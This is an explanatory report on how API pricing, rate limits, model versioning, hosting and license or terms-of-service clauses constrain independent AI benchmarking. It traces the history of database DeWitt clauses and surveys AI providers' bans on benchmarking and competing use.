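# Cost, API access and license terms as limits on independent AI benchmarking

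## How outsiders test a model they can only rent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two widely used examples are GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must repair 500 real faults in published software. Developers run such tests on their own models and announce the scores at launch. Independent evaluators are people or organizations that test models they did not build and decide for themselves what to test and publish. They rerun the developers' tests or run different ones, so that buyers, researchers and governments do not have to rely on the developers' figures.

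Evaluators cannot run most of the strongest models on their own machines. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access under a contract it wrote. The company being tested therefore sets the price, limits how much the evaluator can use the model, and can close the evaluator's account. Companies designed these arrangements to sell software, and an evaluator is usually just another paying customer.

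### One run, from the account to the published score

A university researcher who wants to test a leading commercial model on GPQA Diamond first needs an account and a key, a secret string that identifies whose request it is. Anthropic, for example, requires a key in every request. The researcher's program sends text through an API (application programming interface) to the model on the provider's computers, and the provider bills for the reply. Some models are not open to every account holder. OpenAI's *Compare models* shows no allowance for free accounts on the company's top model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* describes specialized cybersecurity models that need a separate application and approval. An evaluator who doesn't meet the provider's conditions for access can therefore be shut out before testing begins.

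Opening an account also means accepting the provider's terms of service, which restrict what a customer may do with the model. Asking it science questions causes no trouble, but testing whether it would help with a cyberattack looks to the provider much like a real request for that help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of outside assessment, reports that some security researchers have to violate terms of use to do their work. The risk of suspension mostly constrains people who test for dangerous behavior.

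Every API request names a model, and researchers want that name to refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that customers can request, because a score means little unless everyone knows which model earned it. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is instead a pointer, which the company moved to a newer model in August 2026, so a score under that name applies only to the model it pointed to on the day of the test. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, will stay fixed for as long as the name exists. It also warns that the machinery around the model, including the safety filters and the method of picking each next word, can change, which may cause small differences in behavior. Outsiders have no direct way to check for a silent update, an unannounced change to the served model or its settings. Snapshots also expire. *Deprecation notice*,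 an OpenAI email that a customer reposted on the company's forum, lists dated versions due for shutdown on July 23, 2026. Once a version is shut down, nobody outside the company can repeat a result on it.

The researcher's program then sends the questions to the model. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words, and the provider meters them. Running a trained model this way is called inference. For a multiple-choice test, the program needs little more than a template that tells the model how to answer. Software repair takes more because the model has to open files, run code, look at the result and try again. The program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns is called a scaffold. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and one complete attempt by an agent at one task is a rollout. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs and collects benchmark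 results, reports in its guide *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching scaffolds alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

The main constraint at this step is the rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens one account may send per minute or day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one million tokens a minute at the lowest of three account levels and 40 million at the highest. At the lowest level, sixteen passes through GPQA Diamond would take about a quarter of an hour, using about 16 million tokens at an assumed 5,000 per question. Testing agents takes more tokens. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which used 2.5 billion tokens. That volume would take nearly 42 hours through a single account at the lowest level, even if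 nothing went wrong.

A typical scoring program searches each reply for a phrase such as "Answer: C" and gives no marks if it doesn't find one. Under that rule, some weak models have done worse than chance. Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing earns 25%. An error message or a reply that breaks off halfway also looks like a wrong answer unless the evaluator notices and asks again. Evaluators can score only what the provider returns, and some APIs withhold log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token). Some also hide or summarize the reasoning tokens that the model writes before answering.

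Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model. At that price, the sixteen passes above, which are nearly all output, would cost about $630. A single pass would cost about $39, but scores vary between passes. Epoch AI saw one model score between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, attributed the spread to chance on such a small test, and normally runs most models sixteen times. Cost therefore limits both how precise a result can be and how many models an evaluator can cover. Costs grow quickly for agent evaluations, on which Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000.

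When the researcher finally publishes, the terms of service may matter again, and so may the developer's displeasure, since the same company will supply the next model. Readers will also compare the new score with the developer's own and may not be able to explain the difference. When Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI averaged 55% over sixteen runs, with a margin of three points. Epoch AI blamed differences in settings but could not say which, because testers often leave out the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond now agree with independent ones. Agreement is harder to get on agent benchmarks, where far more can vary.

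### Models an evaluator can download

Some developers publicly release their models' weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behavior. Such models are called open-weight models, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them.

Several of the problems described above disappear when evaluators can download a model's weights. The developer cannot silently update the copy on an evaluator's disk, and there is no account to suspend. The evaluator can read every reasoning token, every log-probability and the model's internal state. The developer also cannot recall the weights once people have them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a safety concern, but it also makes results easier to reproduce.

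Evaluators still need hardware to run an open-weight model, and its cost varies enormously. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100, a data-center chip, according to OpenAI's *Models*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters by the count of the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an evaluator would need 18 of them to load the model. Licenses can also restrict how evaluators use open-weight models. In its model database, Epoch AI classifies some models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Google's Gemma 4 31B, as open-weight with restricted use.

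Because of the hardware needed to run open-weight models, many evaluators rent those too, from companies that host them, which brings back much of the problem. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to the same open models through different hosts, changing nothing else, and the scores differed for every model it tried. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, and others cut replies off below the length they advertised. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach Amazon's service when requests went through OpenRouter, a reseller, so all three effort levels produced the same performance. Epoch AI concluded that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in its results, and that hosts did noticeably worse with new models, the ones evaluators most want to test, than with established ones. An evaluator can check a hosted open model by running its own copy and comparing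 the results, which is expensive, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude.

Evaluators who test only models they can download miss the most capable ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in Epoch AI's combined index of capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months. During the lag, a new closed model reaches its first customers and people most want to know what it can do, but only those who rent it can find out.

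### Who the evaluators are, and what they can see

The researcher in the example had black-box access, which means they could send inputs and see the outputs but nothing in between. Brundage and colleagues describe deeper kinds of access. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access adds the weights and everything the model computes internally. Separately, a developer may share material from outside the model, such as training data, source code or a version without the usual refusals. The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Brundage and colleagues count a view of the model's written reasoning as gray-box, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it as black-box.

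Inputs and outputs are enough to rank ten models on 198 science questions, but they are weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous, because a different prompt might have drawn the ability out and nobody can try every prompt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) judges output-only audits insufficient for rigorous safety assessment for similar reasons, while granting that deeper access raises security concerns for developers. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, most evaluators got only black-box access through an API.

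Academic groups usually pay for access to models from grants or rely on their universities. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM benchmarks for researchers* (2026) describes a Stanford project that tested 18 models on 35 images and six benchmarks, nearly 3,800 combinations per run, through the university's API gateway. Kapoor and Stroebl's agent leaderboard, based at Princeton, is a larger academic effort. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median API bill for running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, which a funded laboratory can afford but a student working alone often cannot.

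Nonprofits vary more. Epoch AI is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations. It tests models already on sale and includes other people's results for benchmarks that are too expensive for it to run. METR (21 to 50 staff, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate) and Apollo Research (15 to 20) study dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior, and developers sometimes let them test models before release. A few nonprofits now also have embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with staff-like access.

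Government institutes have the most money and generally the best access. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before launch, with access beyond the public API. But the UK institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

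Commercial benchmarking firms can treat API bills as a business expense, so they can afford to test nearly every model on the market. Artificial Analysis, the best known, scores open and closed models on the same index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) cites the firm's June 2026 scores of 51 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5. Like the academics, the firm usually works from model outputs.

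Journalists generally have the least to spend. A subscription or an ordinary API account covers a few hundred prompts for a few dollars, which is enough to catch a chatbot giving bad medical advice but rarely enough to measure how often it does. The press mostly relies on the other evaluators for measurements. For example, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK institute that open models run four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

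## Database licenses that forbid publishing benchmark results

Software companies restricted what customers could publish about their products decades before anyone sold access to a language model. The best-known restriction is the DeWitt clause, a license term that forbids customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent. It dates from the 1980s and is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin whose test results angered Oracle.

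### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 DeWitt's group was finishing DIRECT, an experimental machine for running databases, and wanted to know how fast it was. No standard test existed, so DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote one. They generated artificial tables of up to 10,000 rows and timed a fixed set of queries, such as picking out one row in a hundred or matching the rows of two tables. They ran the queries on DIRECT and on several commercial products, which they identified by name.

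Oracle performed badly in the tests reported in *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983). It took 194 seconds to select 100 rows from 10,000 without an index, while the commercial version of Ingres, a rival product, took 38 seconds. The researchers could not find the cause but thought it obvious that Oracle had "serious performance problems". DeWitt's *The Wisconsin Benchmark* reports that Oracle needed more than five hours for one query that matched two tables, and Ingres about two minutes. Another product, the IDM 500, was as slow as Oracle on that query.

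Oracle could have objected to at least one part of the setup, its memory allowance. The team tried to give Oracle a megabyte of memory for data, but it did not run reliably with that much, so they cut the amount to about 50 kilobytes. They then tried Ingres with only 40 kilobytes and saw almost no difference, which suggests that memory was not Oracle's problem. In a note dated December 1983, DeWitt warned that the figures described the products at one moment and that new releases would perform differently. The shorter conference version of *Benchmarking Database Systems* covered only Ingres and the IDM 500, so readers had to get the full technical report for Oracle's results.

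DeWitt's accounts of what followed grew more specific over time. In a book chapter drafted around 1990, he wrote that the chief executive of one company had repeatedly contacted the department chairman to complain of unfair treatment. He named nobody and did not mention firing. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, quotes him as saying that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, called the chairman and said, "You have to fire this guy." After DeWitt joined Microsoft, Computerworld quoted him telling much the same story and joking that Ellison had not quite understood tenure. He told Dyck that "everybody" soon added a clause against publishing benchmark numbers. Several database companies have since written that Oracle's clause came first and that the benchmark prompted it.

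The story that Ellison also banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin students has less support. An old version of DeWitt's Wikipedia page stated it as fact, and Muffett quoted the passage in *The DeWitt Clause* and asked whether it was true. One reader replied that DeWitt had told "this anecdote" in class in about 1997, but did not say whether DeWitt had included the ban. Luu repeats the ban only as something people say in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking*, and adds that Oracle now hires from Wisconsin. DeWitt does not mention the ban in the remarks that Dyck and Computerworld quote.

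### What the clause forbids

Oracle's developer license forbids customers to "disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior consent". Customers may still run the tests. A bank choosing a database, for example, can time Oracle against a competitor on its own data and buy whichever is faster, but it needs Oracle's permission to tell other banks what it found. The clause does not limit Oracle's reasons for giving or refusing permission, so the company can approve flattering results and block the rest.

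Other vendors forbid benchmarking itself, whether or not the customer publishes the results. Luu quotes a Salesforce agreement that bars customers from using the service to monitor its performance or for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

The clause spread beyond databases. Microsoft put it in the licenses for its database, SQL Server, and its XML parser, a component that reads structured text files. Luu reports that it reached compilers and cloud services. Oracle (2025) applies the ban to hardware as well as programs in its reseller terms from October 2025. DeWitt told Dyck in 2002 that IBM still had no such clause, which he counted in the company's favor.

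### Anonymous products and missing results

Database papers often compare a named system with "DBMS-X". Olsson and Xin, writing for the database company Databricks in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, say the DeWitt clause is a primary reason. Vendors also hid competitors' names in their marketing. In *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*, SingleStore admits that its benchmarks had labeled competitors "DB-A". Such comparisons may still tell researchers something about a technique, but buyers cannot use them to choose a product, and nobody else can check them against the unnamed product. A comment under Ozar (2018), *The DeWitt Clause*, quotes a programmer explaining that he had converted his timings into made-up units so that readers could not compare the commercial databases.

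Other results were never published. Bray, a software developer, wrote in 2003 that he had read a good performance study of XML software that Microsoft's license kept from being published. Cube, a company whose product connects to many databases, says some people do not run a benchmark when they know they cannot publish it. Luu suspects that Salesforce's term is why a service that tracked the reliability of cloud providers left Salesforce out. This evidence is anecdotal, and the size of the loss is unknown because nobody can count the tests that people decided not to run.

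DeWitt's experience suggests that published comparisons can lead vendors to improve their products. Because his group had named the products, vendors answered with new figures at every release and had to fix the weaknesses the test exposed. By his account, the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. Afterward the Wisconsin researchers grew wary of starting another fight, and two later benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users each covered only one system. Vendors ignored them, and neither caught on. DeWitt called the caution a mistake, though he thought the lack of a single headline number had also hurt the two benchmarks.

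### The vendors' defense

Vendors say they need the clause because outsiders get benchmarks wrong, sometimes on purpose. Ozar, a SQL Server specialist, sympathizes and argues that without it, people with something to sell would publish biased numbers obtained by questionable methods. A Microsoft employee quoted by Bray says testers ignore published setup advice and then report that the product is many times slower than a competitor's.

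Database benchmarks can mislead because speed depends on settings, hardware and even the distance between machines. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, written for the database company PlanetScale, Dicken says that people often run benchmarks badly through ignorance or malice. Even experts disagree about results. In 2021 Databricks claimed to be 2.7 times faster than its competitor Snowflake on a standard test, but Snowflake published different results for the same test and claimed that the two offered comparable value for money.

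Bray answered that shoddy benchmarks are certain to appear, but that the market, like an electorate, is reasonably good at sorting them out in the long run. That may be too optimistic about buyers who lack the time or skill to check. A better objection is that the clause blocks good tests along with bad ones and lets the company with the most to lose from an accurate but embarrassing result decide what gets published. The IBM license that Luu quotes takes a narrower approach, which deals with misconfiguration without giving IBM a veto. Customers may publish if they disclose their complete method, install the latest fixes and follow IBM's tuning advice.

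### New York's case against Network Associates

The best-known legal test involved antivirus and firewall software. Network Associates, which sold the McAfee products, put a notice on its disks and download page telling customers not to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its approval. In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion asked permission to include the company's Gauntlet firewall in a comparison of six products. The company apparently refused, and the magazine published anyway. Network Associates objected to the result, quoting the notice, and according to eWEEK demanded a correction or retraction.

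Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated and then sued. In January 2003 a judge of the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court, ruled for him. The ruling, set out in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, depended on how the company had presented the ban. The notice told customers to read the license and then listed "other rules and regulations", including the two bans. The license did not contain them and stated that it was the entire agreement, so a customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the bans came from some law or outside authority. The judge held that this could deceive people, which was enough under New York's consumer protection law without proof that it had deceived anyone.

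The judge prohibited the notice and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before restricting publication of tests or reviews again. She put off any penalty until the company had counted the copies it had sold with the notice.

The ruling left most DeWitt clauses alone. The judge did not decide Spitzer's other argument, that the restriction was illegal in itself, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. A company that puts its ban inside the license, as Oracle does, avoids the contradiction that lost Network Associates the case. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) describes the decision as a warning to vendors, but also advises making all the agreements for a product consistent.

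In 2002 a model state law on software contracts gained a provision against terms that stop end users from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by early 2003, and critics doubted that "end user" covered magazine reviewers.

Congress passed a broader measure, the Consumer Review Fairness Act, in 2016. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop an individual customer from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of a product or service. A benchmark result fits that description well, so the Act probably protects a programmer who accepts a license in their own name and posts some timings. Universities and companies are the most able to run a large benchmark, but their position is weaker because the Act covers contracts imposed on individuals who had no meaningful chance to negotiate. The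 Act also makes an exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which a vendor might argue covers performance figures.

### Audited tests and reciprocal clauses

The database industry developed its own way to publish comparisons. Jim Gray, a researcher at the computer maker Tandem, realized from the Wisconsin paper that its tests timed big searches and matches, while he cared about huge numbers of small transactions. Gray (1999), in *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach*, recalls writing a paper about a transaction test, with contributions from about 25 people. They published it in 1985 as "Anon et al." to avoid having to get lawyers at five companies to agree. The paper led to the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that writes benchmarks and sets the conditions for publishing official results. Typically a vendor tests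 its own product, an approved auditor checks the run, and the vendor publishes the configuration and price along with the score.

These tests mattered commercially. In Software Memories' *Oracle*, an industry analyst recalls advising vendors in the 1990s that poor TPC results would put them at a severe disadvantage. Oracle had an internal policy called "Win All Reviews" while its license restricted what customers could publish. But audited tests are a poor substitute for independent ones, because vendors choose whether to enter and can tune their products for the test, and everyone else has to accept the council's choice of task. DeWitt complained to the same analyst that the transaction tests had led the industry to neglect the analysis of large data sets.

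Reciprocal clauses are a more recent approach. Amazon's cloud terms allow customers to publish benchmarks if they supply everything needed to repeat the test. Customers who do so also agree that Amazon may test their products and publish the results, whatever their own licenses say. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) likens this to copyleft, the open-source rule that anyone who distributes a modified program must share it on the same terms. A competitor that publishes figures on Amazon loses its own license's protection against Amazon's tests, while an academic with no product only has to document the test. The idea predates cloud computing. Law Insider's *Benchmark Testing* reproduces a clause from the software company Novell that banned other software makers from publishing benchmarks without consent and let Novell test the products of any competitor that did so anyway.

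### Who dropped the clause and who kept it

Databricks replaced its DeWitt clause with a reciprocal one in November 2021, during its dispute with Snowflake. Snowflake then dropped its ban. SingleStore had dropped its ban by June 2022, saying it had never used the clause. PlanetScale still prohibited benchmarking then but has since switched to reciprocal terms.

Oracle's developer license still banned publishing benchmark results in September 2026. Cube's survey of other vendors dates from June 2022, and some may have changed their terms since, as PlanetScale did.

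| Vendor | Running a test | Publishing the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Allowed | Needs consent | Oracle, September 2026 |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Allowed | Needs written approval | Cube, June 2022 |
| Google Cloud | Allowed, except on behalf of a very large cloud provider without consent | Needs written consent, details for repeating the test and reciprocal testing rights | Cube, June 2022 |
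| Elastic Cloud | Forbidden | No separate rule | Cube, June 2022 |
| Amazon Web Services | Allowed | Allowed with details for repeating the test and reciprocal testing rights | Cube, June 2022 |
| PlanetScale | Allowed if fair and in good faith | As for Amazon, but not for test versions of features | Dicken, after June 2022 |

The timing suggests that companies dropped the clause more because of competition than because of openness, the reason they gave. Databricks had just set an official TPC record and wanted people to compare it with Snowflake, and Snowflake would have looked evasive if it had kept its own ban. Network Associates changed its wording only after the attorney general had asked for documents, and his office found similar language still in use months later. Disapproval inside a company seems to have had less effect. In a 2018 comment under Ozar's article, DeWitt wrote that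 he and colleagues in Microsoft's SQL Server group had all agreed that the company should drop its clause, but nobody pushed for the change and the clause stayed.

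## What AI providers' terms say about benchmarking

A few AI providers' customer contracts explicitly ban benchmarking, as some database licenses do. More ban using the service to compete with the provider, which may or may not cover benchmarking. Evaluators need to know which kind of contract they have agreed to before they run a test.

### Which terms apply

Providers often have one contract for people who chat with a model on a website and another for people who use the API. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys, so those terms, not the consumer terms, apply to a researcher who tests Claude through the API. Either contract may also bind customers to other documents, such as an acceptable use policy. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found Google's rules especially hard to piece together. They included general API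 terms, separate terms for the Gemini API and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and Davidson, Burnat and colleagues thought users would struggle to know which ones applied to them.

Terms also change often. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2024) for businesses allowed either side to end the contract on five days' notice if no order was open. By May 2026, the business version of *Terms of Service* (2026) from xAI, which makes the Grok models, let the company close any account at any time and keep the prepaid fees. The company now contracts as SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence). The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), issued in October, requires 30 days' notice to end the contract without cause and a refund of unused fees if the company ends it. Evaluators should keep a dated copy of the terms in force on the day of the test, since readers may later find different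 ones.

Clauses about performance, monitoring, competition, automated access, confidentiality and publicity can all restrict a test or its publication, so searching a provider's terms for the word "benchmark" is not enough.

### Bans that name benchmarking

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has the clearest ban on benchmarking. Its API terms of April 2025 prohibit customers from accessing the service to monitor its performance or "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes" (Cohere, 2025). The Salesforce agreement described earlier uses the same phrase. Cohere's ban dates back to at least September 2022 (Cohere, 2022). Its marketplace terms of July 2026 repeat the ban in different words and also forbid using the model's outputs for benchmarking (Cohere, 2026).

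Cohere's ban is stricter than Oracle's, which covers only publication. Read literally, Cohere's wording would stop a bank from comparing its model with a competitor's before choosing one, even if the bank kept the result private. Cohere's *Usage Policy* has limited exceptions for research, but they apply only to that policy, and the benchmarking ban is in the contract. A researcher who asks for permission should make sure it covers both the policy and the contract.

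xAI's business terms banned benchmarking from December 2024 at the latest. The May 2026 version told customers not to use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". An evaluator could argue that the words around "benchmark" concern attacks on computer systems, so the clause was never about asking a model science questions. But nothing in it limits the ban in that way. The same contract required customers to evaluate the accuracy of the outputs for their own purposes, and let xAI use anonymized data from their accounts for its own benchmarking.

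The October terms dropped that list of prohibitions and refer customers to an Acceptable Use Policy, which the company can update separately. Evaluators should check the policy before assuming the ban is gone. They should also read the confidentiality clause, which treats "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information, which customers may not disclose to outsiders without written approval. The clause could work as a DeWitt clause even though it doesn't mention benchmarks.

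An evaluator could argue that a benchmark score is not confidential information, because the contract defines that as information one side disclosed to the other, and the evaluator worked out the score itself. The evaluator, as the customer, also owns the model's outputs. But these arguments may fail, and losing could be expensive because the contract's general cap on damages, a year's fees, does not apply to breaches of confidentiality. A publicity clause also bars each side from using the other's name without written approval. The clause is probably meant for advertising, but read literally it would stop an evaluator from naming the provider whose model it tested.

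Companies that host other developers' models may also ban benchmarking. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". An evaluator could therefore break the host's terms by testing an open-weight model, even if the model's license allows testing. Downloading the model avoids the host's terms, but the license still applies. For example, the policy for Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere's research arm, banned generating outputs for commercial purposes, including to benchmark products or services (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

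### Competing-use clauses

A competing-use clause forbids customers to use a service or its outputs to build a rival product. The wording varies a good deal.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Date of wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | March 2023 | Henderson and Lemley |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | "develop any products or services that supplant or compete with our Services" | May 2024 | Henderson and Lemley |
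| Google, Gemini API | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | May 2024 | Henderson and Lemley |
| Microsoft, AI services | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" | July 2024 | Henderson and Lemley |
| xAI, business terms | Help develop a product "similar to or competitive with any Service" | May 2026 | xAI |
| Cohere, marketplace terms | Build or train "a similar or competitive product or service" | July 2026 | Cohere |

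In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall still found competing-use clauses in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral, though the older wordings may have changed.

The OpenAI and Google wordings are the easiest for an evaluator to comply with, because a university that publishes a score has not developed a model. Anthropic's wording covers products and services of any kind, so it might restrict a firm that sells testing tools if Anthropic sold similar ones. Microsoft's wording is the broadest. A published benchmark can show a competitor where its model is weak, and a determined lawyer could argue that this indirectly improves another AI service.

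Evaluators who also build models are most at risk of breaching these terms. A company that tests a competitor's model to decide what to fix in its own is arguably using the service to help develop a rival product, which xAI's May terms forbade in nearly those words.

### Reverse engineering and automated access

Bans on reverse engineering rarely affect an ordinary benchmark, which only scores answers. They matter more to researchers who want to learn, from the outside, how a model works. Google's Gemini terms of May 2024 banned attempts to extract or replicate the underlying model, and xAI's May 2026 terms banned attempts to obtain source code. Those terms also banned tools that "probe" the service, a word that could easily cover tests of a model's safeguards.

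Bans on automated access mostly affect tests of chatbots and apps. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 prohibited collecting output by program "except as permitted through the API", so API customers could automate their tests, but anyone testing ChatGPT's website had to type in the questions by hand. The consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* from April 2026 also banned access by bots. A consumer app may behave differently from the API, so testing only the API can miss what most people see. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned automated tools for generating images altogether, which made a large test impossible without breaking the rules.

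### How many providers restrict benchmarking

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and reported in August 2026 that six restrict benchmarking. They counted Cohere because it explicitly bans benchmarking, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI because their clauses on competing uses could plausibly cover it. The other three companies were Meta, DeepSeek and AI21.

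The count overstates how common outright bans are. In the study's coding, only Cohere's terms name benchmarking. xAI's business terms of May 2026 also banned it explicitly, but the study does not mention this, perhaps because it relied on a different xAI document. So in 2026, before xAI's October revision, two of the nine providers named benchmarking in their terms, and four had clauses that would cover it only if interpreted broadly. One person did the coding, and a second checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers.

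The study also counts the remaining three providers as permitting benchmarking, which may be too generous. It did so because their terms had neither kind of clause, but a contract that doesn't mention benchmarking doesn't guarantee an evaluator continued access. The count is still useful as a measure of uncertainty, because at four large providers a cautious university lawyer could not simply tell a researcher that the terms allow the test.

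### What researchers may test

A benchmark can also violate a provider's terms because of its subject. Davidson and colleagues collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, then checked the other four companies' terms against the list and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. Anthropic's terms had rules in all fifteen of the study's broad categories, and xAI's had rules in seven.

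The researchers found several rules that could restrict ordinary research. OpenAI required its approval for national security or intelligence uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting it. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI restricted profiling people by their behavior or personal traits, which is a common method in computational social science. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all had rules against impersonating people, which is a problem for psychologists testing whether participants can tell a chatbot from a human.

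As with cyberattack tests, an evaluator's prompts can look just like the prohibited use. Testing how well Claude recognizes emotions requires prompting it to do so, and the terms don't make clear whether a harmless purpose makes that acceptable. Tests that try to get past a model's safeguards conflict more directly with the rules. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such work would be prohibited even when researchers do it to find weaknesses.

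The study is weaker evidence about what happens in practice. It included no interviews with affected researchers, so it shows which projects the terms might forbid but not which ones anybody abandoned. It covers benchmarking only briefly, noting that the terms may cause difficulty for companies that want to use these models as a point of comparison. It proposes a standard addendum, modeled on academic licenses for software and data, that would explicitly allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

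### Why providers want these clauses

The main commercial reason for these restrictions is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities for much less than the original developer spent. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model whose outputs resembled ChatGPT's. Stanford researchers built it from Meta's open Llama weights and answers from OpenAI's systems. xAI added an explicit ban on distilling its models' behavior between its December 2024 and May 2026 terms.

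Benchmarking can look like distillation to the provider, because in both cases one account sends thousands of varied prompts and a program records the answers. Evaluators who publish full transcripts may also supply training data to people who never agreed to the provider's terms.

A provider can forbid distillation without forbidding benchmarking. SpaceXSI's October business terms ban training AI systems on the model's outputs unless an order form allows it, and that ban does not depend on any rule about benchmarking. It could still apply to an evaluator who trains a grading program on the model's answers. Cohere's marketplace terms list training a competing model and benchmarking as separate forbidden purposes, so the benchmarking ban must have another purpose. Cohere may fear misleading comparisons, as database vendors do, or accurate ones that show its models performing worse than competitors'.

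Henderson and Lemley have limited sympathy for clauses that restrict competitors. They point out that AI companies trained their own models on other people's material, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. They are more sympathetic to rules against harmful uses such as disinformation, because developers have few other ways to prevent such uses once a user gets around technical safeguards.

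### Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI

In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API under a competing-use clause. Abraham and Bucknall cite the case as evidence that providers can use such clauses against benchmarking, because press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns.

The companies' public statements at the start of August were more reassuring for evaluators. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed on that point and said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

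If Anthropic would allow a direct competitor to benchmark Claude, it probably did not read its clause as banning universities or nonprofits from benchmarking. But a statement to the press is not a contract term, and Anthropic could change its mind. The case also shows that testing is hard to separate from product development when the customer builds models too.

### Whether the terms are enforceable

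Courts might not enforce many of these terms. Software companies can usually enforce a license through copyright, because a customer who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the program. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that AI companies probably cannot do this. US copyright law requires a human author, which a model's outputs generally lack, and the companies mostly disclaim ownership of the outputs. Model weights come from an automated training process and are arguably functional, like the methods and procedures that copyright does not protect.

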